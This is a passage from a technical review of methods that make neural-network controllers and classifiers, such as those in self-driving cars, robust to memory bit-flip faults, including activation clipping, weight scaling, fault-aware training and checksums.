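Some wrong labels are more dangerous than others. Geissler and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on MIOVision, a dataset of traffic-camera images with 11 classes. They sorted the classes into vulnerable road users (such as pedestrians and cyclists), other road users (such as cars), and background. They called an error critical if it moved an object into a less vulnerable group, for example by labelling a pedestrian as a car or a car as background. An error in the other direction would probably only make a vehicle more cautious.

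Weight faults mostly turned other classes into "car", the class with the most training pictures, and many of these errors weren't critical. Activation faults most often produced "background", which is always a critical error. The replacement rules reduced critical errors by at least roughly the same proportion as errors overall. Confusing a pedestrian with a car made up about a fifth of the critical errors from weight faults, and zeroing or Backflip prevented more than 99% of those cases. Zeroing or Backflip also prevented more than 91% of the most common critical confusions from activation faults.

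This is good evidence that the rules don't achieve their low SDC rates by fixing only the harmless mistakes. But the grouping is crude, because it counts mistaking a truck for a car as harmless and doesn't account for where the object is or whether anything is about to hit it.

### Tuning the bounds

Tighter bounds protect better but alter more healthy values, as the tests on Dave showed. *FT-ClipAct* (Hoang, Hanif and Shafique, 2019) searches for the threshold in each layer that best balances these two effects. It sets every activation above that threshold to zero and does not change the weights.

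If the layer's largest recorded activation is, say, 30, the search first tests thresholds of 0, 10, 20 and 30. For each threshold, it flips random weight bits at several fault rates and measures the network's accuracy at each rate. The threshold's score is the area under the curve of accuracy against fault rate. If 10 scores best, the search next tests four evenly spaced thresholds from 0 to 20. It stops when the scores barely differ or after a fixed number of rounds. The best threshold was always below the largest recorded activation.

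When one weight bit in two million was flipped, the method raised the accuracy of AlexNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, from 51.16% to 69.36%, compared with 72.8% without faults. At a tenth of that fault rate, the worst of 50 unprotected runs had an accuracy of 13.66%, hardly better than guessing, while the worst protected run stayed close to 72.8%.

The search needs no retraining and only a small set of images, but it takes many fault injections. Testing four thresholds at six fault rates, with 50 repetitions at each rate, takes 1,200 tests. Repeating this for five rounds on each of VGG-16's 13 convolution layers would take 78,000 tests. That is practical with small images, but if each test were a one-minute simulated drive, the search would take 54 days.

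Hoang and colleagues also tuned for far more faults than a car is likely to have. Their fault rates went up to one bit in 100,000, which would be 6,800 flipped bits at once in a network the size of LBC. A threshold that is best for thousands of flips is probably too low for a car that nearly always has none.

*FitAct* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2021) goes further and gives every neuron its own bound, which in a convolution layer means one for each position in each feature map. Maximum activations vary widely between neurons, so a bound that suits the whole layer is far too high for most of them. For example, a layer's bound might be 20 while one of its neurons never exceeds 2 in normal operation. If a fault raises that neuron's output to 15, only the neuron's own bound catches it.

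Nobody could tune that many bounds by trial and error, so FitAct trains them. Training needs a function without sudden jumps, so FitAct replaces the abrupt drop to zero with a steep slope:

output = max(0, x / (1 + e^(s · (x − b))))

The neuron's bound is b, and s, a positive number, sets the steepness. The published formula is equivalent if its steepness is negative; with a positive steepness, it would remove small values and keep large ones. The output is almost exactly x when x is well below b, half of x when x equals b, and almost zero when x is well above b. Each bound starts at the neuron's largest recorded activation. Training then adjusts the bounds and keeps the weights fixed. It adds a penalty proportional to the average of b², which pushes the bounds down, while the usual accuracy term penalizes any reduction that makes the network worse.

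Ghavami and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, with weights stored as 32-bit fixed-point numbers and about three bits in a million flipped:

| Network | Without faults | FT-ClipAct | FitAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 95.03% | 52.47% | 84.81% |
| VGG16 | 93.57% | 61.63% | 90.28% |

Ranger gave almost no protection at this fault rate, which would be equivalent to about 2,000 flipped bits in LBC. Ghavami and colleagues attribute this to the large positive values that clamping leaves behind, as in the example of the map full of 20s. They also flipped bits in FitAct's stored bounds, so the results include damage to the protection itself.

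Training the bounds for ResNet50 took 21 minutes, compared with 340 minutes for the original training. The protected networks ran 4.5% to 11.1% slower and used 0.6% to 5.4% more memory. For the object detector in the earlier time budget, an 11.1% slowdown would add about 2.8 milliseconds per image, more than a third of the 7.5 milliseconds available.

Giving each neuron its own bound, as FitAct does, may work less well for driving than for small photographs. The top of most driving frames shows sky, so the neurons for that region could end up with very low bounds. If the car then came to a steep hill or a low bridge, FitAct might remove fault-free activations in the part of the picture that had changed.

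### Object detectors and transformers

The case for zeroing an out-of-range activation depends partly on ReLU. After a ReLU, zero is the lowest possible value and usually means that a feature is absent. Many transformer layers have no ReLU after them, and their healthy outputs can be negative. If a feature's normal values lie between 5 and 9, zero is also abnormal.

Activation functions that allow negative outputs also make more weights dangerous, because no ReLU removes the enormous negative sums that a corrupted negative weight can produce. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) cites an earlier study that found this effect in image classifiers. Backflip and rescaling would need changes for layers that use these functions, because both methods set any value below the lower bound to that bound.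 If the bound is −20, a corrupted map can end up full of −20s.

*Global Clipper* tests range restriction on DINO-DETR and Lite-DETR, two transformers that find objects in images. Their attention blocks, which compare different parts of the image, contain linear layers and a softmax, which turns numbers into shares that add up to 1. Bounding the softmax would harm the network's accuracy, so the method bounds the linear layers. The table shows the percentage of images in two driving datasets for which one flipped bit changed DINO-DETR's detections or produced infinity or NaN.

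| Pictures and fault | No protection | Clamp, activation functions only | Zero, activation functions only | Clamp, linear layers too | Zero, linear layers too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, activation | 6.0% | 6.3% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| KITTI, weight | 7.0% | 6.6% | 6.0% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| BDD100K, activation | 5.7% | 5.8% | 6.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| BDD100K, weight | 8.6% | 7.8% | 8.8% | 3.3% | 2.8% |

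In this network, where the bounds were placed mattered far more than the replacement rule. Bounding only the activation functions had almost no effect. With faults in the first of the four linear layers in an attention block, 12% of images had faulty detections. Bounding all four layers reduced this to 1%, as did bounding only the value and output projections.

The choice between clamping and zeroing mattered much more in Lite-DETR. Its detection score on KITTI (average precision, where higher is better) was 85.6 without faults and about 81 with them. Adding bounds to all the layers lowered the score to about 68, a larger drop than the faults caused. A hybrid that zeroes out-of-range values after activation functions but clamps them in linear layers restored the score to about 85.6. *Global Clipper* reports the clamping and zeroing versions under one label, but zeroing in the linear layers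 is the more likely cause of the drop, because the hybrid differs from the zeroing version only in those layers.

The results on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, fit this explanation less well. Zeroing only after the activation functions cut Lite-DETR's score from 75.5 to about 55, yet the hybrid, which also zeroes there, scored about 75. Anyone who wants to use zeroing in a transformer should first check the model's accuracy with zeroing in place and no faults.

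In YOLOv3 and SSD, two convolutional detectors, zeroing out-of-range values after the activation functions worked better than clamping them, as it had in the classifiers.

### An independent comparison

Researchers who invent a protection usually choose which networks and faults to test it on. In *Comparing Application-Level Hardening Techniques for Neural Networks on GPUs*, Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2025) ran the same tests on five existing techniques, using five small image classifiers. The techniques included Ranger and Adaptive Clipper, which replaces each ReLU with a bounded function and retrains the whole network. Despite its name, Adaptive Clipper clamps values instead of setting them to zero, so the comparison includes no zeroing rule.

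The table gives the relative loss of accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a loss of 25%. Each weight fault flips the top exponent bit of one weight. The processor faults imitate a defective arithmetic unit in a GPU, which corrupts many activations in blocks, and the figures are for the highest error rate tested.

| Network | Weight fault: unprotected | Ranger | Adaptive Clipper | Processor fault: unprotected | Ranger | Adaptive Clipper |
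|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 | 39.1% | 11.2% | 9.8% | 28.5% | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| MnasNet | 47.9% | 38.9% | 41.6% | 51.8% | 52.9% | 53.9% |
| MobileNet V2 | 16.7% | 16.6% | 7.4% | 24.4% | 20.3% | 16.7% |
| ResNet18 | 39.5% | 24.8% | 24.2% | 18.9% | 9.8% | 11.3% |
| SqueezeNet | 42.1% | 24.7% | 20.6% | 37.9% | 13.1% | 8.5% |

Ranger reduced the loss from weight faults in four of the five networks, but the loss remained large in three of those four. Geissler and colleagues also found that clamping is a weak defence against corrupted weights. Ranger barely helped MobileNet V2 because that network's activation functions already clamp at 6. This low limit may also be why MobileNet V2 lost the least without protection.

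Retraining can reduce fault-free accuracy by more than it improves accuracy under faults. Adaptive Clipper lowered MobileNet V2's fault-free accuracy from 78.99% to 74.46%, a loss of 4.5 percentage points. When a top exponent bit flipped, it raised accuracy from 66.48% to 70.03%, a gain of 3.6 points. Because faults are rare, the loss outweighs the gain. SqueezeNet's fault-free accuracy rose by 5 points, which suggests that the original network hadn't finished training.

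Esposito and colleagues estimate from operation counts that Adaptive Clipper slows a network by 0.3% to 3.5% and Ranger by 0.7% to 7.5%. This estimate for Ranger is higher than the slowdown in its original tests, partly because Esposito's team placed a clamp after every layer.

The other techniques were less dependable. Swap ReLU6, which limits activations to 6 and moves the limit to just after each convolution, increased ResNet18's loss from weight faults to 50%. A median filter, which replaces each value with the middle of three neighbours, prevented three of the five networks from reaching acceptable accuracy. Computing everything three times and taking a majority vote removed the loss from weight faults, because each run had its own copy of the weights, but it tripled the computation.

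### Rules tested on driving controllers

Of these studies, only the one by Chen and colleagues includes driving controllers. They tested both clamping and replacing ReLU with tanh on Dave and Comma.ai, and tighter clamping on Dave. All these driving tests used arithmetic faults and recorded frames. Chen and colleagues tried zeroing and random replacement only on VGG16. The evidence for zeroing, Backflip, the map average and trained bounds comes from classifiers and object detectors.

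Zeroing should keep some of its advantage over clamping for weight faults in Dave and LBC, because they also use convolution layers followed by ReLU. However, the remaining error may not be safe. A classifier can still give the right label after losing one feature map, but a steering network may steer slightly too far left on every frame, and those errors add up.

LBC's output needs particular care because each waypoint is an average of positions weighted by a heatmap. If a rule sets an entire heatmap to zero, the formula divides zero by zero and returns NaN. If a rule clamps every cell to the same bound, the waypoint lands in the centre of the image, which looks like an ordinary command to drive straight ahead.

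## Keeping stored weights within a small range

A clamp on activations acts after a corrupted weight has filled a feature map with wrong values. An engineer can instead limit the weight before the network uses it. Some methods do this each time the computer reads a weight, which takes time on every frame. Others change the training so that each flip does less harm, and add no computation while the car drives.

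### Checking each weight against its trained range

The simplest method records the smallest and largest weight in each layer after training. If the computer later reads a weight outside that range, it uses the nearest bound or zero instead. Suppose a layer's weights lie between −0.5 and 0.5. For the earlier example of a weight of 0.05, the check gives these results:

| Format | Flipped bit | 0.05 becomes | Error after clamping | Error after zeroing |
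|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10^37 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 32-bit float | sixth exponent bit | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 32-bit float | second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10^−21 | 0.05 (missed) | 0.05 (missed) |
| 32-bit float | sign | −0.05 | 0.10 (missed) | 0.10 (missed) |
| 8-bit integer | sign bit | −0.45 | 0.50 (missed) | 0.50 (missed) |
| 8-bit integer | next bit down | 0.30 | 0.25 (missed) | 0.25 (missed) |

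Setting an out-of-range weight to zero usually leaves a smaller error than setting it to the bound, because most weights are closer to zero. It also doesn't affect a fault-free network. Weights don't change while the car drives, so any weight outside its trained range must be faulty, whereas unusual scenes can push correct activations over their bounds.

The range check misses flipped signs and any error that stays within range. For example, flipping the fifth exponent bit of 0.001 gives 0.256, which is large for a weight in this layer but still within range. The check catches almost nothing in the 8-bit format, because the scale already maps the largest integer to the layer's largest weight.

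If the software keeps a weight only when it lies inside the range and otherwise uses zero, a NaN becomes zero, because comparing NaN with either limit of the range returns false.

Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021) tested a range check on a simulated drone in *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*. The drone's network mapped each camera image to one of 25 movements. They widened each layer's weight bounds by 10% and skipped the calculations for any weight outside them, which has much the same effect as setting it to zero. With random bit flips in the weights, the protected drone flew 39% farther on average before a collision than an unprotected drone with the same kind of faults. The check needed no retraining and added less than 3% to the running time. The 39% figure doesn't show how close the protected drone came to fault-free flight.

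The check should also take little computation in a driving controller. Dave would need about 500,000 comparisons per frame, less than 2% of the number of multiplications it performs (27 million). In LBC, 5.9% of random double flips caused a hazard, close to the 6.3% that hit the top exponent bit. If flips in that bit caused the hazards, a range check would prevent most of them.

### Multiplying weights before storage

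Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024), in *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling*, multiply each layer's weights by a constant c before storing them, and divide by c after reading them. If a flip changes the stored number by e, the error in the weight W is only e/c:

(cW − e) / c = W − e/c

They choose the largest c that keeps every stored number below 2:

c = 1.9999 / (largest weight magnitude in the layer)

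In a layer with weights up to 0.5, the scaling factor c is about 4, so the computer stores a weight of 0.05 as 0.2. Excluding flips of the top exponent bit, the worst exponent flip turns the stored 0.2 into 0.8, which becomes 0.2 after dividing by 4, an error of 0.15. Without scaling, the worst such flip turns 0.05 into 0.8, an error of 0.75.

The limit is 2 because of the floating-point format. For numbers from 1 up to 2, every exponent bit except the top one is already 1, so flipping one of them can only shrink the number. A flip outside the top exponent bit therefore can't raise a number from below 2 to above it. After the division, a corrupted weight can't be noticeably larger than the layer's largest trained weight, so scaling limits the weights as a clamp would, but without any comparisons.

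Scaling doesn't help with the top exponent bit. Flipping it still turns 0.05 into 1.7 × 10^37, and any weight scaled to between 1 and 2 becomes infinity or NaN. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh therefore assume that ECC protects this bit or that software clamps the stored values to between −2 and 2. Setting the bit to 0 on every read would be simpler, and would restore the correct weight because the bit is 0 in every number between −2 and 2.

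The table shows the accuracy of four photograph classifiers with one bit in 1,000 flipped in the 32-bit weights (excluding the top exponent bit) and one in 10,000 in the 8-bit weights.

| Network | 32-bit, no faults | With faults | Faults and scaling | 8-bit, no faults | With faults | Faults and scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.55% | 2.68% | 34.26% | 51.24% | 6.35% | 38.18% |
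| ResNet18 | 69.76% | 14.78% | 53.29% | 66.87% | 32.59% | 63.88% |
| ResNet50 | 76.15% | 4.83% | 53.78% | 72.26% | 14.38% | 68.80% |
| DenseNet169 | 75.59% | 7.02% | 56.67% | 71.81% | 16.02% | 67.97% |

According to the formula, the label on the runs under "With faults" would mean that their weights were scaled to a maximum of 1. The gain over unscaled weights could therefore be different.

The 8-bit gains probably don't apply to most 8-bit networks. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh used a format with one fixed range, about −2 to 2, for every layer. In that format, a flipped sign bit changes the stored number by 2, and dividing by 3.94 reduces that error to 0.51. Without this method, the 8-bit weights in the earlier example have almost the same error, 0.504, because their scale already fits the layer.

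The method needs no retraining. Clamping lowers accuracy slightly if a network has weights above 2, but only two weights in the four networks were that large. The reported loss for AlexNet is 1.05 percentage points, from 57.55% to 56.50%. The 57.55% is probably a misprint, because the fault-free accuracy elsewhere in the paper is 56.55%, which would make the loss 0.05 points.

The method adds one division per weight at run time. In a network that uses only ReLU, the computer can instead divide the final outputs once by the product of all the constants. This shortcut cut AlexNet's fault-free accuracy to 54.13%, which Fuengfusin and Tamukoh attribute to rounding. It also fails with sigmoid or tanh, so it wouldn't suit Supercombo's recurrent layer, which uses both.

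### Passing weights through a saturating function

Another way to prevent enormous weights is to pass every weight through a function that levels off. In *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness Against Fault Injection Through Non-linear Weight Transformations*, Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024) store a weight w but have the network use tanh(w) or softsign(w) = w / (1 + |w|). Both functions keep the result between −1 and 1. Training uses the same function, so the network learns weights that work with it.

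If a bit flip turns a stored weight of 0.05 into 1.7 × 10^37, tanh reduces it to 1, leaving an error of 0.95. A clamp at 0.5 would leave about half that error. Softsign can also turn infinity into NaN, because software that computes the formula literally divides infinity by infinity.

The table shows accuracy with one bit in 100,000 flipped. This time the faults include the top exponent bit.

| Network and pictures | Function | 32-bit, no faults | 32-bit, faults | 8-bit, no faults | 8-bit, faults |
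|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | none | 92.34% | 38.61% | 91.08% | 60.12% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | softsign | 92.50% | 90.64% | 91.21% | 89.68% |
| ResNet18, 1,000 classes | none | 69.76% | 0.10% | 66.87% | 48.04% |
| ResNet18, 1,000 classes | tanh | 70.33% | 67.26% | 67.05% | 62.58% |

At ten times this fault rate, none of the functions kept ResNet20 working, and ResNet18 lost more than half its accuracy.

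Fuengfusin and Tamukoh trained ResNet20 from scratch for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), but adapting a trained ResNet18 to tanh took only five. While driving, the computer must reapply tanh each time it reads a weight, because storing the results would leave them unprotected. For LBC, that could mean 21 million evaluations per frame.

These experiments compare the saturating functions only with unprotected weights. A range check would also remove the enormous values, and it needs no training, so there is no evidence yet that a saturating function is worth the extra work.

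### How 8-bit storage limits the error

Integer storage limits how much a bit flip can change a weight, but the limit depends on the scale, which is the size of one integer step. The scale is the layer's largest weight divided by 127. The worst flip, in the sign bit, changes a weight by 128 steps, or 128/127 of that largest weight.

When all the weights in a layer share one scale, a single unusually large weight makes every sign-bit flip in that layer worse. If one weight is 2 and the rest are below 0.5, flipping the sign bit of any of them changes its value by about 2, compared with about 0.5 without the large weight. *SANAI* (2026) uses a separate scale for the weights behind each feature map, so a large weight worsens flips only among the weights for its own map.

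Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, measured how much these details matter. They wanted to run chips at a lower voltage to save energy, so they tested far more flips than radiation would cause. Their network classifies CIFAR-10 images and has 5.5 million weights, or 44 million bits at 8 bits each. The table shows the percentage of images it got wrong. Random guessing would get 90% wrong. Each row after the second adds one change to the row above.

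| Storage method | No faults | 0.05% of bits flipped | 0.5% of bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scale for the whole network | 4.63% | 86.01% | 90.71% |
| One scale per layer | 4.36% | 5.51% | 24.76% |
| Range need not be centred on zero | 4.36% | 6.47% | 40.78% |
| Integers without a sign | 4.42% | 6.97% | 17.00% |
| Rounding instead of cutting off decimals | 4.32% | 5.10% | 11.28% |

All five versions are about equally accurate without faults, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal that the first one is fragile. In the best version, 22,000 random flips raised the error by less than one percentage point.

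A smaller range also helps with fixed-point numbers. Wan and colleagues tried using 4, 7 or 10 bits for the whole-number part of their drone's 16-bit numbers, and the version with 4 whole-number bits tolerated bit flips best. Its range covered all the trained weights and left the least room for larger errors.

Eight-bit storage also reduces the number of bits exposed to faults. LBC would have 170 million weight bits instead of 680 million. Engineers can convert a network without retraining it, but it may lose accuracy. In the scaling experiments, the fixed-range 8-bit format reduced accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Stutz and colleagues avoided such a loss by including quantization in training.

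### Clipping weights during training

Stutz and colleagues also limited the weights during training. After each update, they set any weight outside a fixed range, such as −0.1 to 0.1, to the nearest limit. This adds almost no computation to training and none afterwards.

Making weights smaller doesn't by itself make them safer. If every weight in a layer is halved, the error from a sign flip is halved too, so the damage is proportionally the same. Stutz and colleagues attribute the benefit of a small range to how classifiers learn. Training rewards high confidence, which requires large differences between the classifier's outputs. If no weight can be large, the network has to combine many weights to produce those differences, so each weight matters less.

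To test whether the pressure for confidence matters, researchers trained a clipped network to aim for 90% confidence instead of 100%. With 1% of bits flipped, its error was 29.40%, compared with 13.08% for a network clipped the same way but trained with the usual target. This is good evidence that the pressure matters, which makes the benefit of clipping uncertain for steering networks. Dave learned to match a human driver's steering command, so its training didn't reward ever larger outputs. With clipping, it would still have to produce sharp steering commands from small weights, which might also make it rely on more of them.

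Lowering the weight limit from 0.1 to 0.05 raised the fault-free error from 4.82% to 5.44% but cut the error with 1% of bits flipped from 8.93% to 7.18%. At 0.025, both errors were higher than at 0.05. The type of normalization layer, which keeps activations at a standard size, also affected the error. With batch normalization, the common type, the clipped network's error with 1% of bits flipped was 18.32% instead of 8.93%.

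Rahaman and Bhunia (2026), in *LEAN*, penalize only outliers, the weights beyond the 99th percentile of their layer, and train for ten more epochs. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this halved the average change from a sign flip and left the accuracy at 95.1%. When they flipped actual sign bits one at a time, the average increase in loss for the 100 most harmful flips fell from 0.031 to 0.012. The penalty has less effect in layers without outliers. In the first convolution layer, the largest weight was only 1.7 times the 99th percentile, and 92% of the highly sensitive weights remained so even with the full method, which adds a second penalty.

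### Training with flipped bits

Fault-aware training flips bits while the network is learning. In the version by Stutz and colleagues, each training step works as follows:

1. Clip the weights and convert them to integers.
2. Run a batch of pictures and calculate how the weights should change.
3. Flip random bits in a copy of the weights and repeat the calculation with the same pictures.
4. Add the two changes together and apply them to the undamaged weights.

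Injecting bit flips during training roughly doubles the work of training but does not slow the trained network. The flips begin only after the network has learned the basics, because flips from the start can prevent it from learning at all.

*Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) added a version of clipping with a separate limit for each layer. The table shows classification errors for the same 8-bit network, with 1% of bits flipped during fault-aware training.

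| Training | No faults | 0.5% flipped | 1% flipped | 1.5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.32% | 11.28% | 32.05% | 68.65% |
| Clipping, one limit | 4.82% | 6.95% | 8.93% | 12.22% |
| Clipping, one limit, with flips | 4.90% | 6.36% | 7.41% | 8.65% |
| Clipping per layer | 4.96% | 6.21% | 7.04% | 8.14% |
| Clipping per layer, with flips | 4.62% | 5.62% | 6.36% | 7.02% |

Most of the improvement comes from clipping. Results on small, easy images may be too optimistic. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, flipping 0.001% of the bits raised an ordinary 8-bit network's error by more than 7 percentage points.

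Training has to use different bit flips at each step. When Stutz and colleagues trained a network on one fixed pattern with 2.5% of bits flipped, its error was 7.41% on that pattern and 61.59% on random patterns. A car maker therefore couldn't train a network on one chip's faults and use it in a whole fleet.

Training with weight faults also gives little protection against activation faults. With 0.5% of activation bits flipped, it reduced the error only from 21.58% to 19.83%. Training with faults in weights, inputs and activations together reduced that error to 13.51%, but doubled the fault-free error to 9.16%. With 1% of weight bits flipped, the error was also higher, at 11.09% compared with 6.36% after training with weight faults only.

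In *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*, Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2025) report that fault-aware training let MobileNetV2 tolerate three times as many faults before losing 1% of accuracy. A small digit classifier tolerated over 50% more. The training didn't change either network's fault-free accuracy.

This result is weaker evidence about weight faults than it may seem. Vinck and colleagues chose new random faults for every run and spread them over weights, inputs and layer outputs, so a flipped weight didn't persist from one picture to the next. They also trained with the same number of faults as in each test, whereas a car maker would have to choose one number in advance. They assumed that hardware protects the 32-bit biases and running sums, which were the most sensitive to faults and made training unstable when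 faults were added to them.

In *Improved robustness of FPGA dataflow accelerators for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Noto (2025) extended fault-aware training to already trained networks and ran the resulting networks on a real chip. Noto injected the faults into activations, so the experiments don't measure protection against corrupted weights.

The training method in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* could suit steering better because it is designed for networks that output a number. It penalizes the squared difference between the network's output with and without sign flips. In a steering network, this would directly penalize any change a flip makes to the angle.

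### Fault-aware training on a drone

No published study appears to have tested these weight limits or fault-aware training on a network that steers a car. The closest evidence comes from simulated drones. In *BERRY*, Wan, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2023) trained a drone to reach a destination without hitting obstacles, and flipped bits in its 8-bit weights and activations during training. They then tested 500 fault patterns at each error rate. The table shows the share of successful flights.

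| Bits flipped | Ordinary training | Fault-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 88.8% |
| 0.01% | 84.0% | 88.6% |
| 0.1% | 69.2% | 84.4% |
| 0.5% | 48.6% | 79.2% |
| 1% | 33% | 74.8% |

The network has 1.1 megabytes of weights, so 0.01% is about 900 flipped bits. That many flips lowered the ordinary network's success rate by 4.4 percentage points. If each flip contributed equally, a single flip would cause about one more failure in 20,000 flights. Fault-aware training would therefore help very little in a car with one or two random flips in its 8-bit weights, but it did not worsen flying without faults.

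This drone also chose from 25 movements, so, like a classifier, it could tolerate small output errors that would change Dave's steering.

### Random and selected flips

Tests with random bit flips can easily miss flips that are harmful only in combination. Suppose three particular bits crash the car only if all of them flip. In a test that flips 1% of bits at random, the chance that all three flip is 0.01³, or one in a million. Stutz and colleagues averaged their results over 50 random patterns, which would almost certainly miss this combination. Fault-aware training with random flips would also rarely include it, so the network would have little chance to learn to withstand it.

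Limiting the size of each error doesn't prevent deliberate attacks, because an attacker can choose flips that stay within the limit. Gao and colleagues disabled a robot controller with three selected flips, even though its 8-bit weights already limited the size of each error.

Stutz and colleagues also trained their network on flips chosen to do the most damage. Up to 320 such flips pushed an unprotected network's error above 90%. This training reduced the error to 26.22%, but 320 flips are only 0.0007% of the network's bits. With 1% of the bits flipped at random, or about 440,000, their best networks had an error below 7%.

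Rahaman and Bhunia used a different attack, which tries the most promising flips at each step and keeps the most damaging one. It reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to chance level within 50 to 100 flips, whether they had trained the network normally, with their own method or with any of four published defences. Sign flips in 1,000 random weights, tested one at a time, had no measurable effect. Rahaman and Bhunia didn't test the networks of Stutz and colleagues, so the two sets of results don't show which training method protects better against an attacker.

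Their network did survive when they combined the training with an error-correcting code for the most sensitive 1% of weights. It kept about 94% accuracy after 300 selected flips, while a normally trained network with the same code failed by 200 flips. They assumed that the code corrects every flip in the weights it covers, which is true only if an attacker can't put too many flips in one code word before the computer repairs it.

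## Detecting and repairing corrupted weights in memory

The car's computer can find a corrupted weight and repair it, whereas limiting the weight's size makes it less harmful but leaves it wrong on every frame. An exact repair needs either a clean copy or enough extra bits to work out the original value, while an approximate repair needs fewer extra bits or none.

### Checksums and clean copies

Software can add up each block of weights once, store the sum, and repeat the addition later. If the sums differ, a bit has flipped, and the software reloads the block from a clean copy. For 32-bit floating-point weights, it should treat each weight's stored bits as an integer when adding, because floating-point addition rounds and could hide a small change.

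Checking weights against stored sums takes little memory or arithmetic. With one 4-byte sum per 4,096 bytes of weights, LBC needs about 83 kilobytes of sums, or 0.1% of the size of its weights. Checking all of Dave's weights takes about 250,000 additions, less than 1% of the number of multiplications it does for one frame.

A simple sum misses two bit flips that cancel out, such as when one weight gains 64 steps and another loses 64. Two random flips in the same block of 32-bit weights cancel out about once in 64 cases. A cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a kind of checksum that takes slightly more computation, catches every pair of flips in a block this small.

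*RADAR* (2021) is a checksum method designed to stop attackers. It keeps the simple sum, but a secret random key determines whether each weight is added or subtracted, so an attacker can't tell which flips would cancel out. Each sum also combines weights from separate places in memory, such as every eighth weight, so damage to neighbouring weights affects different sums.

### How long a bad weight can affect the car

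If the software checks every weight once every N frames, a corrupted weight can affect up to N frames before it is found, and about half that many on average. If the car's storage delivers 1 gigabyte per second, reloading all of LBC takes another 85 milliseconds, or three frames at 30 frames per second.

The table uses the earlier drift formula for a car at 54 km/h on a straight road. It assumes that the fault turns the wheels by a constant angle until the reload ends.

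| Time between checks | Longest time with the fault | Drift at 1° | Drift at 3° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 4 frames (0.13 s) | 0.01 m | 0.04 m |
| 10 frames | 13 frames (0.43 s) | 0.14 m | 0.41 m |
| 30 frames | 33 frames (1.1 s) | 0.88 m | 2.6 m |

A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres of clearance on each side. Checking once per second is therefore too slow even for a 1-degree error, but checking every ten frames keeps the car in its lane with either a 1-degree or a 3-degree error. With the 3-degree error, the car would be pointing about 7 degrees off course when the reload ended, so the repaired controller would have to steer it back.

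Checking all of LBC's weights once every ten frames means reading 8.5 megabytes per frame. At a memory speed of 20 gigabytes per second, this takes about 0.4 milliseconds, a small part of the 7.5 milliseconds left over in the earlier time budget.

Reloading only the damaged block is much faster than reloading the whole network. The transfer itself takes about 4 microseconds, although storage usually needs longer than that to start a read. A second copy in main memory would avoid this delay, but it would double the memory the weights take up and could suffer bit flips too. The software should verify the clean copy's checksum before using it, wherever the copy is stored.

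If the memory has SECDED, the memory controller reports a double flip as soon as the processor reads the damaged word. The software can then reload the block before the network uses the weight, so the fault need not affect any frames. Checksums are still useful for triple flips, which SECDED can miss. If a memory cell is permanently defective, reloading the weight into the same place won't help, so the software has to store the weight elsewhere.

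### Error-correcting codes in spare bits

SECDED's check bits increase memory use by 12.5%. *In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN* (Guan, Ning and colleagues, 2019) avoids this increase by storing the check bits inside 8-bit weights.

In a study of nine image classifiers, more than 99% of the weights had a magnitude below 64, although a signed 8-bit integer can go up to 127. In a weight between −64 and 63, the second-highest bit always matches the sign bit, so it can store other data.

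Eight weights fill a 64-bit word. If the first seven are small, each has one spare bit; the eighth can have any value. The seven spare bits hold check bits for the other 57 bits, which is enough to correct one flip and detect two in the word. After the check, the hardware copies each small weight's sign bit back into its spare bit.

The network has to learn to keep large weights only in every eighth position. After each training step, Guan and colleagues set any weight in the other positions that is above 63 to 63, and any that is below −64 to −64. SqueezeNet's accuracy was 11.54% after the first step but reached 57.11% after about four epochs, compared with 57.01% before the change.

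The table shows the loss of accuracy when one in every 1,000 weight bits is flipped. The parity method adds one bit per weight to detect errors and sets faulty weights to zero.

| Network | Unprotected | Parity and zeroing | SECDED | In-place code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 21.93% | 1.04% | 0.96% | 0.93% |
| ResNet18 | 72.96% | 4.35% | 2.80% | 2.96% |
| SqueezeNet | 64.83% | 8.16% | 5.37% | 5.19% |

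These may be relative losses. They can't be percentage points, because Guan and colleagues elsewhere report starting accuracies of only 69.07% for ResNet18 and 57.01% for SqueezeNet. Either way, the in-place code protects about as well as SECDED.

It also can't repair two flips in one word. It needs extra wiring in the memory's error-correction hardware, so a car maker couldn't add it with a software update. For an 8-bit version of LBC, it would save only 2.7 megabytes. Ko and colleagues describe another code for 8-bit weights, VAPI, which can repair two flips. It uses 14 of every 64 bits for checking and needs no retraining.

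### A parity bit in each 32-bit weight

The lowest bit of a 32-bit floating-point weight has almost no effect on its value. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters against Bit-flip Faults* (Baradaran, Baradaran and colleagues, 2025) uses this bit as a parity bit. Before deployment, the bit is set so that every weight contains an even number of ones. If a weight later contains an odd number, the software replaces that weight with zero.

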